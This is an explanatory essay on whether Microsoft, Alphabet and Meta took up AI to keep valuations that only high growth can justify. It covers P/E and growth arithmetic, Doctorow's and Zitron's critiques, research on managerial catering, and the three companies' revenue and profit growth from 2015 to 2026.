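# Can mature technology companies sustain high growth and valuations by moving to a new technology?

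## How does expected growth determine a technology company's share price?

Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent company of Google) and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) built their businesses on personal-computer software, web search and social networks, respectively. All three now spend very large sums on artificial intelligence (AI). Critics argue that the companies had filled their original markets and took up AI to keep share prices that only fast growth could justify. Simple arithmetic shows that a share price can depend heavily on future growth, as this argument assumes.

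A growth stock is a share whose price depends on investors expecting profits to grow much faster than the economy for years. A company is mature when most potential customers in its main markets already buy its products and investors expect its profits to grow about as fast as the economy. Successful growth companies tend to become mature, but it is less clear whether a new technology can reverse that process for a very large company.

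### What a shareholder owns

A share is a claim on part of the cash that a company will pay its owners through dividends or share buybacks. The company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The price-earnings ratio, or P/E, is the share price divided by yearly earnings (profit) per share. A "forward" P/E uses expected earnings for the coming year, so a forward P/E of 20 means that investors pay $20 for each dollar of profit expected that year.

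Investors pay more for a dollar of profit at some companies than at others. In 2012 Google's market value nearly matched that of Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods, although Procter & Gamble earned more than twice as much, according to McGraw Hill's *Valuing Growth Opportunities*, a textbook case. Before Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, it suggested a price of $108 to $135 a share, more than 100 times its earnings. Google's existing businesses could not justify that price, so buyers would have been paying mostly for investments it had yet to make.

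Shareholders cannot take out all of a growing company's profit, because some of it has to go back into the business. Free cash flow is the cash that operations bring in minus capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Fast growth usually needs more investment, which leaves less free cash in the early years. The size of this reduction depends on the return on invested capital, which is yearly after-tax operating profit divided by the money invested in the business. At a return of 25%, $100 of new investment adds $25 to yearly profit, compared with $9 at a return of 9%.

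Cash that arrives later is also worth less today. Investors convert future cash into today's value using a discount rate, which is the yearly return they require. *The Math of Value and Growth* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) describes this rate as the return an investor could reasonably expect from an asset of similar risk. At a rate of 9%, $109 due in one year is worth $100 now, and $100 due in ten years is worth about $42.

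### The formula and a worked example

The simplest case is a company whose profit grows at the same rate for ever. Its price follows from three numbers:

Forward P/E = (1 − g/R) / (r − g)

Here g is the growth rate, r is the discount rate and R is the return on new investment. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, derives this relation in *Earnings Multiples*, a chapter of a valuation textbook. A company that earns R on new investment must reinvest the fraction g/R of its profit to grow at rate g. The numerator, 1 − g/R, is the fraction left for shareholders. The denominator, r − g, comes from adding up an endless series of payments. If shareholders receive D next year and the payment then grows at rate g, the series is worth D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … today, which sums to D/(r − g) as long as g is smaller than r.

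If a company makes a profit of $1 per share next year, earns a 25% return on new investment and grows 3% a year forever, it reinvests 3/25 of its profit, or 12 cents per share, and has 88 cents left. At a discount rate of 9%, the share is worth $0.88 divided by 0.06 (the discount rate minus the growth rate), or about $14.70, which is a P/E of about 14.7.

Now suppose that investors expect 15% growth for ten years, followed by 3% for ever. The formula cannot handle the fast years directly, because 15% exceeds the discount rate, but one can value the two periods separately and add them:

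1. During the fast years the company reinvests 15/25 of its profit, or 60%, and pays out 40%. Shareholders receive $0.40 in the first year and, with 15% growth, about $1.41 in the tenth. Those ten payments together are worth $4.73 today.
2. In year eleven profit reaches $3.62. The company now reinvests only 12% and pays out $3.19. By the constant-growth formula, all the payments from that year onward are worth 3.19/0.06, or about $53.14, at the end of year ten.
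3. Ten years of discounting at 9% means dividing by 1.09¹⁰, or 2.367, which turns $53.14 into $22.45 today.
4. The sum of $4.73 and $22.45 is about $27.17, a forward P/E of about 27.

(This follows the textbook version, which keeps reinvestment at 60% through year ten. A company that saw the slowdown coming and cut back a year earlier would have a P/E of about 28.)

More than four-fifths of that price pays for cash that shareholders will receive after the tenth year. Real valuations also depend mostly on later years. *Competitive Advantage Period* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) reports that when analysts forecast ten years or less in detail, they commonly assign 70% or more of the total value to the years after the forecast.

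If investors stop expecting ten years of fast growth and instead expect 3% growth from the start, the P/E drops from 27.2 to 14.7 and the share price falls by about 46%. This can happen even if the company has lost no customers and next year's profit is still $1.

Small revisions to expected growth can move share prices a long way. In a model with a discount rate of 6.7% and a 20% return on new investment, Mauboussin and Callahan cut expected growth from 15% to 12%. This reduced next year's profit by only 2.6% but the P/E implied by the model by a quarter, from 52.2 to 39.0. *The disparity between long-term and short-term forecasted earnings growth* (Da and Warachka, 2011) gives a rule of thumb, derived from the constant-growth formula, that one extra percentage point of long-term dividend growth raises the price of a share trading at 20 times its dividend by about 20%. A sharp fall after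 a slightly disappointing earnings report may therefore be reasonable if the report has changed what investors expect for the following decade.

The discount rate has a similarly large effect. In one example in *Earnings Multiples*, a company's expected growth stays the same, but investors raise their required return from 11.5% to 14.25% because the company looks riskier. Its P/E falls from 28.75 to 14.87.

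### The value of growth opportunities

If the company in the worked example had flat profits, it would not need to reinvest for growth. The formula would reduce to 1/r, giving a P/E of 1/0.09, or 11.1. The value of growth opportunities is the part of a share price that would disappear if investors expected profits to stay flat for ever. At a P/E of 27.2, it is 27.2 minus 11.1, or 16.1, which is about 59% of the price.

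The economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani set out this way of dividing a company's value in 1961. *Opportunities and Expectations* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) applied it to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies, and found that growth opportunities made up 35% of the index's price on average between 1961 and 2025. They make up a much larger share of the price of the company in the example.

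The name is slightly misleading, though. McKinsey's *All P/Es are not created equal* warns that a two-part division can make a slow-growing company look like a fast-growing one. A consumer-goods manufacturer with strong brands may grow no faster than the economy but still have a high P/E, because it earns excellent returns on the little it reinvests. McKinsey recommends valuing ordinary growth at high returns separately. In the worked example, ordinary growth (3% for ever) accounts for 13 of the 59 percentage points. The other 46 depend on the ten fast years, and the company would lose them if investors reclassified it as mature.

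### When growth adds nothing

The calculations so far assume a 25% return on new investment. If the return is only 9%, the same as the discount rate, the company must reinvest a third of its profit to grow at 3%, which leaves 67 cents of each dollar. Dividing 0.667 by 0.06 gives a P/E of 11.1, the same as for a company that does not grow.

Other growth rates give the same P/E, because when R equals r, the numerator of the formula becomes (r − g)/r, the r − g terms cancel, and the P/E is 1/r. Even a burst of 15% growth would not raise it. The company would need $1.67 of new investment for every dollar of profit, so it would have to raise money from outside investors, who would require their own 9% return. If new investment returned only 6%, growth would lower the P/E, to 8.3 at 3% growth, and shareholders would be better off if the company stopped expanding.

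Growth therefore adds value only when R exceeds r. Miller and Modigliani, quoted by Mauboussin and Callahan, wrote that the essence of growth "is not expansion, but the existence of opportunities to invest" at better than normal rates. Leibowitz and Kogelman argue in *The Growth Illusion* that a company can raise its profits substantially just by keeping more of its earnings and investing them at the market rate, without creating any extra value for its owners.

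McKinsey illustrates the trade-off between growth and return on investment with two invented companies that share a P/E of 17 and a 10% cost of capital (the discount rate for the whole business). One grows at 13% a year for ten years but earns only 14% on its investment, so it has to reinvest 93 cents of each dollar of profit. The other grows at 5%, earns 35% and reinvests 14 cents. If a software or advertising business that has long needed little capital moves to a technology that requires far more investment per dollar of profit, it may keep growing while each point of growth becomes worth less to shareholders.

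### Why growth slows

A market has a limited number of customers. A service with 100 million users in a market of two billion people can double its users only four times, to 1.6 billion. After that, growth has to come from higher prices, more use per customer, rivals' customers or new products. High profits also attract competitors. *The Growth Companies Puzzle*, a study from the University of Glasgow, found that companies whose share prices imply large growth opportunities do grow, but not in earnings, where the theory predicts growth. It suggests this is because new capacity enters profitable markets and reduces what the original investments earn.

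Researchers call the usual sequence a company life cycle. Victoria Dickinson, an accounting professor at the University of Mississippi, sorts companies into stages by the direction of their cash flows. Companies in the growth stage earn cash from their operations, invest it and raise more from outside. Companies in the maturity stage also earn and invest cash, but return money to shareholders and lenders. Mauboussin and Callahan applied a modified version of her method to non-financial US companies from 1971 to 2024.

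| Stage | Share of sample | Return on invested capital | Yearly sales growth over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 8.7% | −2.9% | 9.0% |
| Growth | 36.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Maturity | 31.8% | 11.1% | 6.8% |
| Shake-out | 6.2% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Decline | 16.9% | −13.0% | 2.4% |

Companies can move backward through these stages. Of those in the maturity stage, 54% were still there three years later and 27% were back in the growth stage. This is weak evidence that giant technology companies can revive, because the sample includes companies of all sizes and the stages are defined by how a company finances itself. A business that pays for all its investment from its own profits and buys back shares counts as mature however fast it grows, and it can re-enter the growth stage by raising outside money.

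A platform shift, which is a change in the basic technology on which products are built and reach customers, can open up a market again. The move from PCs to smartphones is an example. A shift can give incumbents, the companies already established in the market when the new technology arrives, new customers and new things to sell. It can also let entrants, the companies that come into the market with the technology or after it, take the incumbents' existing customers. Some of an incumbent's new sales may also replace its old ones, in which case the new product can grow quickly without the company growing.

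### Growth, valuation and return

A company's valuation, as measured by its P/E, may fall even if its profits grow as fast as investors expected. Suppose the company in the worked example meets those expectations. At the end of year ten, only 3% annual growth lies ahead, so its forward P/E has fallen from 27.2 to 14.7. Its share price has risen from $27.17 to $53.14, or about 7% a year, while its profits have grown by 15% a year.

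Mauboussin and Callahan recount that Microsoft's share price stayed roughly flat for a decade after the dot-com bust, although its sales and profits kept growing. They estimate that the value of growth opportunities fell from 85% of the share price in 1999 to minus 53% in 2012. The negative figure means that investors valued the company at less than its profits would have been worth if they had stayed at their current level.

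Shareholders' returns depend on how a company's growth compares with the growth already reflected in the price they paid. Google sold its shares at $85 in 2004, after some analysts had expressed reservations about the higher range it first suggested. By 2012 the shares stood at $700, a gain of roughly 30% a year for those buyers, but such gains are not typical. Among US companies worth at least $1 billion between 1990 and 2024, Mauboussin and Callahan found a median five-year return of 5.0% a year for the fifth of shares with the largest growth opportunities in their price, compared with 8.7% for the fifth with the smallest. The pattern was uneven between those extremes. *The Return of Return Dominance* offers similar evidence. In several standard models, later earnings growth explains more than 90% of the differences in P/E between companies, but the study finds that differences in later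 returns play a larger role than in those models.

A rising P/E can lift returns for a long time. Morgan Stanley attributed 7.4 percentage points of the US stock market's 16.6% annual return between 2012 and 2021 to growth in earnings per share and 6.9 to higher P/Es, with dividends supplying most of the rest. At that pace, a P/E nearly doubles in ten years, and it cannot keep rising that fast indefinitely. In the worked example, the P/E falls, and a shareholder who pays $27.17 earns 9% a year, including payouts, if everything goes to plan. To earn more, the shareholder needs the company to grow faster than 15% a year or for longer than ten years, or a later buyer to pay more for the payouts still to come.

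## Why would a mature company adopt a new technology to protect its share price?

A company's share price can fall by almost half when investors reclassify it as mature, as in the worked example, so its managers have a reason to look for a new source of growth, or at least something new to tell investors about. Cory Doctorow, a novelist, journalist and digital-rights campaigner, bases his widely read account of the AI boom on this incentive. He developed the account in essays and lectures during 2025 and in a 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*.

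### Doctorow's argument

*Two weak spots in Big Tech economics* (2025), an essay in Doctorow's newsletter Pluralistic, gives the fullest statement of the argument. In March 2025, Amazon had a P/E of 37.65, while the American retailer Target had one of 13.34. Doctorow attributes the gap mainly to expected growth. But a company that has won its market runs short of new customers. Google, for example, has about 90% of the search market, and there aren't enough people left in the world for it to double its users. Doctorow reasons that when growth ends, a company's P/E should drop to that of a mature company, which for Amazon would mean losing about two-thirds of its share price.

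Such a fall hurts shareholders, and Doctorow argues that it also damages the business, because technology companies use their shares as money. They pay skilled staff partly in shares and can buy other companies with them. Target has to earn dollars from customers before it can spend them, whereas Amazon can create shares by "typing zeroes into a spreadsheet". When the price drops, executives lose much of their wealth, and employees who hold devalued shares leave just when the company needs them. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, an interview about the book, Doctorow thinks the motive behind bubbles is material and entirely rational, and criticises writers on the left who blame greed or an ideology of endless growth.

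A company can respond by finding real growth, as Facebook did when it made deals with phone companies that brought in users from poorer countries. It can also offer investors a better story, and Doctorow places the metaverse (a planned network of shared virtual worlds), cryptocurrency and AI mainly in this category. McGuirk (2026), in *Cory Doctorow*, explains that claims about new technologies are useful here because no one is in a position to dispute a claim to a market that does not exist yet, whereas existing firms can dispute a company's claim that it will take over their market.

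Doctorow (2026) argues in *AI solipsists and AI cynics* that investors can think AI is a good investment without thinking that it works. He borrows Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which each judge tries to guess the other judges' favourite.

Companies can tell investors a bigger growth story about AI than they could about cryptocurrency because the promised market is paid work. In a December 2025 lecture quoted by Willison (2025), Doctorow says the promise to investors is that an employer will replace a worker with AI, keep half of the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. He connects this promise to Morgan Stanley's $13 trillion growth story.

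Doctorow has stated the conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. In the March 2025 essay, he wrote that companies promoted these technologies "not solely because they represented a market opportunity", which allows for a real opportunity as well. Six months later, in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, Doctorow (2025) described monopolists with "no more growth potential" who were desperate to convince investors otherwise. The weaker claim is plausible but hard to test. The stronger claim holds only if the companies' older businesses have stopped growing. A shortage of new users does not establish that, since a company can also earn more from the users it has.

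### How sudden is the revaluation?

Doctorow's main example is Meta, which lost about a quarter of its market value in one day in February 2022. *The Conflation Problem* (Pellon, 2026), a critique of Doctorow, puts the loss at $240 billion. Slowing growth was part of the bad news, but Meta also warned that Apple's new privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion in advertising sales that year, and it reported a loss of similar size on virtual reality.

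The Tyee's *Cory Doctorow Predicts AI Bubble Will Burst* (2026) recounts a second example from the book. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, lost $600 billion in market value in a day in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a much cheaper chatbot. Investors feared that Nvidia's existing customers would need fewer chips, not that it would run out of customers. The book warns that a high-flying company that stalls may never recover, but Nvidia's and Meta's shares both later passed their earlier peaks.

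The two-thirds fall "on that day" also requires growth to end earlier than investors expected. Growth usually fades over years, and investors can price in much of the slowdown in advance, as they did in the worked example. Managers therefore have the strongest motive to find a new story when they privately expect less growth than investors do.

### Are highly priced shares free money?

A company can issue new shares without spending cash, but each existing share then becomes a claim on a smaller fraction of the business. Suppose a company with 100 million shares is really worth $1,000 million and wants to buy a firm worth $200 million.

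- If its shares trade at their true value of $10, it has to issue 20 million of them. The original owners then hold 100/120 of a business worth $1,200 million, which is $1,000 million. They have gained nothing compared with paying cash.
- If its shares trade at $20, it issues only 10 million. The original owners hold 100/110 of the same business, or about $1,091 million. They have gained $91 million at the expense of the smaller firm's owners, who accepted overpriced shares.

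A high P/E gives a company cheap funding only if it is higher than the company's prospects justify. If a growth company's shares are fairly priced, the shares it pays its engineers are worth as much as the cash they replace.

Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI* (2026) applies the argument to Google, describing it as a mature company with $132 billion in yearly profits that benefits from paying staff and buying companies with shares priced for growth. The record on acquisitions is mixed. Google agreed in 2025 to buy the security company Wiz, its largest purchase ever, for $32 billion in cash. Microsoft also paid cash for LinkedIn and the games company Activision Blizzard, but Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014 mostly with shares. All three companies have also spent heavily on buying back their own shares, which would make little sense if their managers thought the shares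 were overpriced.

The point about pay is stronger. Share awards make up a large part of engineers' pay at these companies, and an engineer whose award halves in value has a good reason to consider other offers. This could happen even if the shares had been overpriced, so managers may want to prevent a fall whether or not they think the current price is right.

### An industry short of new markets

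In *The Rot-Com Bubble*, a June 2024 essay, the technology writer and podcast host Ed Zitron makes a related argument about the whole industry. He writes that for decades technology companies could count on finding another enormous market, such as search, smartphones, social media or cloud computing, and investors came to expect this. Then, in his view, such markets became scarce. Only 100 million more people came online between 2022 and 2023, the slowest growth in 18 years. Figures from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, showed visits to Google.com down 5.3% since 2021 and visits to Facebook down 27.7%.

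In Zitron's account, the industry responded by promoting cryptocurrency, then the metaverse and then generative AI. In 2021 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he could not overstate how much of a breakthrough the metaverse was, and within two years the company had moved on to AI. Zitron thinks Google, Meta and Amazon could run steady, profitable businesses without growth, but choose not to, partly because "the markets would punish it". Zitron acknowledges not knowing for certain what happened inside the companies.

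The traffic figures are weak evidence of saturation. They leave out apps, which is how most people use Facebook, and sales can rise while visits fall. Zitron's own example of a great new market, Amazon's cloud business, also complicates the argument, because Amazon was already a very large retailer when it found that market. The cloud business looked like a sideline in 2010, when it brought in about $600 million. It brought in $24 billion in the first quarter of 2024 alone.

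Companies that sincerely try many technologies will have many failures, so a run of failures does not show that the next technology is also empty. The three companies also spent very different amounts on each technology. None put a large share of its money into cryptocurrency, and only Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, but all three have made AI their largest investment. The need for a story to tell investors explains the publicity for all these technologies better than it explains the much larger spending on AI.

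Both writers also had a low opinion of the technology. Zitron predicted in 2024 that generative AI would not change the world, and Doctorow wrote in March 2025 that hardly anyone used it, though more than a billion people now do. This mistake does not refute their argument about motive, because a company may adopt a useful technology mainly to protect its share price. Pellon likewise treats whether AI is a bubble and whether it works as separate questions.

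### What economists have found

Michael Jensen of Harvard Business School gave an influential account of how share prices affect managers' decisions in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005). He calls a share overvalued when the company could justify its price only by luck. The chief executive of such a company can tell investors that they are too hopeful, and see the price fall, or can try to make the company appear to justify the price. Bonuses, share options and pressure from analysts all encourage the second choice. The company may begin by buying other firms with its overvalued shares and starting projects that look like growth. When those disappoint, it may turn to misleading accounts and finally to fraud.

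Jensen's leading case was the energy trader Enron, whose market value peaked at about $70 billion. Jensen estimated that the company was worth about $30 billion. Managers destroyed much of that $30 billion while trying to defend the other $40 billion. A hostile takeover, the usual remedy for bad management, does not work on an overvalued company because the buyer would have to pay the inflated price.

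Jensen's mechanism applies only when shares are overpriced, whereas Doctorow writes as if any growth company will eventually face the problem. If a company's share price already allows for a slowdown, the company has no need to hide one from investors.

Managers may also favour growth when nobody is deceived. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, model a company that can concentrate on raising sales or on earning more from each sale. A manager who cares about the current share price concentrates on raising sales if investors are watching sales. Investors have good reason to watch sales if they know the company is trying to grow, because sales are then a better guide to how well it is doing. Each side's choice reinforces the other's, so a company can swing between the two strategies without any change in its customers or its technology.

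This model allows for times when investors do not want growth. After Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, declared a "year of efficiency" and cut jobs. The share price nearly tripled in 2023. In some years, a mature company may therefore please investors more by spending less.

Christopher Polk and Paola Sapienza asked a more direct question in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009): do companies invest more when investors overprice them? The idea, known as catering, is that managers choose projects that investors currently overvalue. In their model, investors overprice a company by a fraction α, the error fades at a rate p, and shareholders need to sell at a rate q. A manager who serves those shareholders keeps investing until the last dollar spent adds only 1/γ dollars of true value, where

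γ = 1 + αq / (p + q)

With fair pricing, α is zero and γ is 1, so the manager invests until another dollar of spending adds only a dollar of value. If investors overprice the company by 40% and shareholders sell as fast as the error fades, γ is 1.2 and the manager accepts projects worth as little as 83 cents per dollar spent. If shareholders sell at one-ninth of that rate, γ falls to 1.04 and the manager requires at least 96 cents.

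No one can observe overpricing directly, so Polk and Sapienza used discretionary accruals as a proxy. These are roughly the part of reported profit that comes from managers' accounting judgements instead of cash or normal business activity. Companies with high discretionary accruals tend to have overpriced shares, and they invested more than others with similar opportunities and cash flow. The link was stronger for companies whose shares changed hands quickly and for those with high research spending, which makes a company harder to value. Companies that invested unusually heavily also had lower share returns afterwards.

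The value of q matters in comparing the three companies. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a majority of Alphabet's. These founders cannot easily lose control because of a low share price, and they do not need to sell their shares soon. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. If catering explained the spending on AI, Microsoft should be the most prone to it and Meta among the least, unless the founders mainly worry about keeping staff.

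### What a new name is worth

The clearest evidence that investors sometimes pay for a mere label comes from companies that changed their names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, examined 95 companies that took internet-related names, mostly by adding ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Their shares returned about 74 percentage points more than expected in the ten days around the announcement. The gain did not fade in the following months, and it was about as large for companies that did little business on the internet as for those that did a lot.

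The ".com" label lost its appeal after the crash. Cooper, Rau and colleagues reported in 2005 that shares in companies that then removed ".com" from their names gained about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. Managers had evidently learned to add or drop the label as investors' tastes changed.

Something similar happened with blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. In December 2017 a small drinks company, Long Island Iced Tea, announced that it would change its name to Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019), a study of American companies' official filings, found that investors overreacted when companies with no record in the field first announced vague blockchain plans, and that the share-price gains later reversed.

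These results do not carry over easily to Microsoft or Google. Most of the renamed companies were tiny, few professional investors followed them, and it was hard to bet against their shares. Dozens of analysts follow each of the giants, and a 74% gain would add more than $2 trillion to a company worth $3 trillion. But a much smaller effect would still be valuable to a company that size. A 2% gain would be worth $60 billion, and a study of price movements could easily fail to distinguish it from ordinary daily price changes.

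Facebook is a rare test case among large companies. Its shares barely moved when it renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and during the following year investors publicly urged it to spend less on the metaverse. The car maker General Motors (GM) is another example. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Doctorow describing Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, as a gamble that investors would decide a "tired old 'mature' car company" was really a technology company. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, but investors never gave it a technology company's P/E, and it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

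Renaming a company costs almost nothing, while AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars a year and reduce free cash flow, so the largest companies are less likely to be building them purely for publicity. Their managers could still be catering to investors, which means spending money on projects they would reject if investors priced those projects correctly.

### Other reasons for the same spending

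The simplest alternative explanation is that AI is a good business opportunity. The companies own data centres, employ researchers and can offer new products to billions of existing users. They also started working on the technology before ChatGPT's release in 2022 made AI popular with investors. Facebook opened an AI research laboratory in 2013, Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. A share-price motive could still explain why spending rose so much after ChatGPT's release, but it is a poor explanation of why the companies adopted AI.

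A company may also invest to protect its existing business. If people ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine, Google loses advertising sales regardless of its share price. This kind of investment can look worthless in the accounts because it may not increase profit. Suppose a business earns $100 million a year but would earn only $60 million without a new product that costs $300 million to build. If it builds the product, it still earns $100 million, but the investment preserves $40 million a year, a return of about 13%.

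A company can be justified in building before there is enough demand if doing so discourages rivals, a strategy called pre-emption. Suppose a new service costs $100 million to build. In today's money, it will bring in $150 million for a company that has the market to itself, or $80 million each for two companies that share it. If one company builds first, a rival can see that it would lose $20 million by following, so it stays out and the first company makes $50 million. If both build at once, each loses $20 million. The strategy depends on rivals seeing the investment, believing it is permanent and deciding to stay out. Those conditions look doubtful for AI, since several very rich companies are building at the same time and the chips soon become outdated.

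Executives mostly say they are investing to avoid being left behind. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than that of investing too much, partly because the company could find other uses for the data centres. Zuckerberg said that month that a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. He later said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of moving too slowly was higher. Doctorow cites this remark as a readiness to waste the money, although Zuckerberg was comparing two risks.

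To illustrate that comparison with invented figures, suppose missing the shift would cost a company $750 billion of its value and spending $200 billion would prevent the loss. The spending is then worthwhile if the chance that AI proves decisive is above 200/750, or about 27%. But managers could justify almost any budget this way by exaggerating the loss, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that the company spends the money and falls behind anyway. The statements are also weak evidence of motive, because a chief executive who wanted only to protect the share price would have good reason to make them too.

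Finally, managers may like running bigger companies. Larger firms tend to pay their chief executives more, and size brings prestige. In an earlier paper (1986), Jensen argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it instead of returning it to shareholders. His main example was the oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration around 1980 although the returns were poor. Share prices tended to fall when oil companies announced bigger exploration budgets, so managers who cared chiefly about the share price would have stopped spending so heavily.

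The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Reason for spending | When spending should rise | If investors object | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the share price | When older businesses slow and investors favour AI | Managers cut back | Returns below the discount rate |
| A good opportunity | When customers want more than the company can supply | Managers continue | Returns above the discount rate |
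| Defending existing products | When AI begins to draw away users | Managers continue | Profits hold up but may not grow |
| Pre-empting rivals | Before demand arrives, and after rivals announce plans | Managers continue while rivals might still give up | High returns if rivals stay out, low returns for all if they do not |
| Managers' taste for size | When the company has spare cash | Managers continue if they can | Returns below the discount rate |

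Later profits alone cannot show whether a company adopted a technology to protect its share price. Poor returns could come from catering, a failed attempt at pre-emption, managers' desire to run a larger company or an honest mistake. A company with a share-price motive could still earn good returns, because enthusiastic investors can fund sound projects. In February 2000, weeks before the dot-com crash, Amazon raised almost $700 million by selling bonds that buyers could convert into its highly priced shares. The money helped it survive, and its business proved to be worth far more than even optimists had thought at the time.

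The timing of the spending and managers' response to falling share prices are better evidence of why a company is investing, although people within it may have different motives. Doctorow (2026), in *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, accepts that some executives sincerely believe AI will transform the world, but argues that others are cynics who find the belief useful. The two groups could approve the same data centre for different reasons, and would disagree about it only once investors stopped rewarding the company for building it.

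## Had Microsoft, Google and Meta stopped growing, and has AI changed that?

Doctorow's stronger claim is that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta had run out of growth when they turned to AI. The two most useful figures in their accounts for testing this are revenue (total sales) and operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business). Operating profit leaves out interest, tax and gains or losses on shares in other firms. The benchmark for a mature company is the growth of the US economy, which was about 5% a year between 2015 and 2025, including inflation.

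### Ten years of accounts

The yearly growth rates below come from the companies' annual reports. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2023 runs from July 2022 to June 2023. The last row covers January to June 2026 for all three companies and comes from *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (Luu, 2026), an essay by the programmer and blogger Dan Luu.

| Year | Microsoft revenue | Microsoft operating profit | Alphabet revenue | Alphabet operating profit | Meta revenue | Meta operating profit |
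|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8% | −35% | 14% | 17% | 44% | 25% |
| 2016 | −9% | 11% | 20% | 23% | 54% | 100% |
| 2017 | 6% | 11% | 23% | 10% | 47% | 63% |
| 2018 | 14% | 21% | 23% | 5% | 37% | 23% |
| 2019 | 14% | 23% | 18% | 24% | 27% | −4% |
| 2020 | 14% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 22% | 36% |
| 2021 | 18% | 32% | 41% | 91% | 37% | 43% |
| 2022 | 18% | 19% | 10% | −5% | −1% | −38% |
| 2023 | 7% | 6% | 9% | 13% | 16% | 62% |
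| 2024 | 16% | 24% | 14% | 33% | 22% | 48% |
| 2025 | 15% | 17% | 15% | 15% | 22% | 20% |
| Compound yearly rate, 2015 to 2025 | 12% | 22% | 18% | 21% | 27% | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | 18% | 19% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

Over the ten years, all three companies grew at least twice as fast as the economy. Microsoft's compound profit growth rate is inflated because about $10 billion of charges, mostly for the phone business it had bought from Nokia, reduced its 2015 profit. Without those charges, the rate would be about 16%. Large fines also reduced Alphabet's profit in 2018 and Meta's in 2019.

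Revenue growth before the pandemic partly supports the critics' view that these companies were running out of room to grow, though the view fits Meta better than Microsoft. Meta's growth fell every year from 2016 to 2020, from 54% to 22%, and Alphabet's fell from 23% in 2018 to 13% in 2020. Growth usually slows this way as a company fills its market. Microsoft, an older company whose sales had stagnated in the middle of the decade, grew faster as customers moved to Azure, its cloud-computing service, which rents out computing power and storage.

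### The 2022 slowdown

The best evidence that the three companies had stopped growing comes from 2022, when Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time since it went public and its operating profit dropped by more than a third. In the third quarter, revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent, rose only 6% and net profit fell from $18.9 billion to $13.9 billion, RTTNews reported. YouTube's advertising sales also fell. Microsoft's growth held up until the last quarter, when its revenue rose 2%. It announced a much larger investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the day before it published that figure in January 2023.

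Much of the slowdown was temporary, although its timing fits Doctorow's account. People spent far more time and money online during the pandemic, which pushed revenue up 41% at Alphabet and 37% at Meta in 2021, so growth in 2022 started from an unusually high base. From 2019 to 2023, revenue at both companies grew by an average of 17% to 18% a year. The strong dollar also reduced the value of foreign sales. At constant exchange rates, Meta's revenue would have risen by about 4% in 2022. Apple's privacy rules were a more lasting problem for Meta because they made its advertisements harder to target.

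The recovery began before the companies were selling much generative AI. Meta has said that advertisers based in China, many of them online shops looking for customers abroad, accounted for 5 of the 16 percentage points of its revenue growth in 2023. Its costs hardly rose that year after it cut thousands of jobs, so nearly all the extra revenue became profit. Operating profit rose 62%, but that only brought it back to the $46.8 billion Meta had earned in 2021.

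### Luu's check of Zitron's claim

In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation. Luu compared these claims with the companies' accounts. In calendar 2024, revenue grew 22% at Meta, 14% at Alphabet and 15% at Microsoft, and by the first half of 2026 all three were growing faster still. Luu also objects that Zitron relied on Similarweb's estimates of web traffic when Meta's own figures showed usage rising, and that a decline in Google's search engine would not have stopped Alphabet from growing through YouTube or cloud computing.

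This is a convincing reply to the claim that these companies were dying, but a less convincing one to the claim about desperation. Luu's figures start in 2023, so they leave out the bad year, and managers who approved AI budgets in early 2023 did not know how quickly growth would return. Some of the later growth also came from AI.

Revenue growth can be expensive too. Meta's operating profit was only 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. It rose about 30% in the first quarter but fell 8% in the second, when revenue rose 28% and costs rose 55% (Meta, 2026). In the second quarter, the company kept 31 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, down from 43 cents a year earlier.

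### Growth without many new users

Doctorow and Zitron both point to a shortage of new users, and Meta's figures confirm it. About 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in June 2026, only 3% more than a year before. In the second quarter, Meta showed 14% more advertisements and its average price per advertisement rose 12%, which together account for the whole 28% rise in revenue. Each person saw about 11% more advertisements, so nearly all the growth came from earning more per user.

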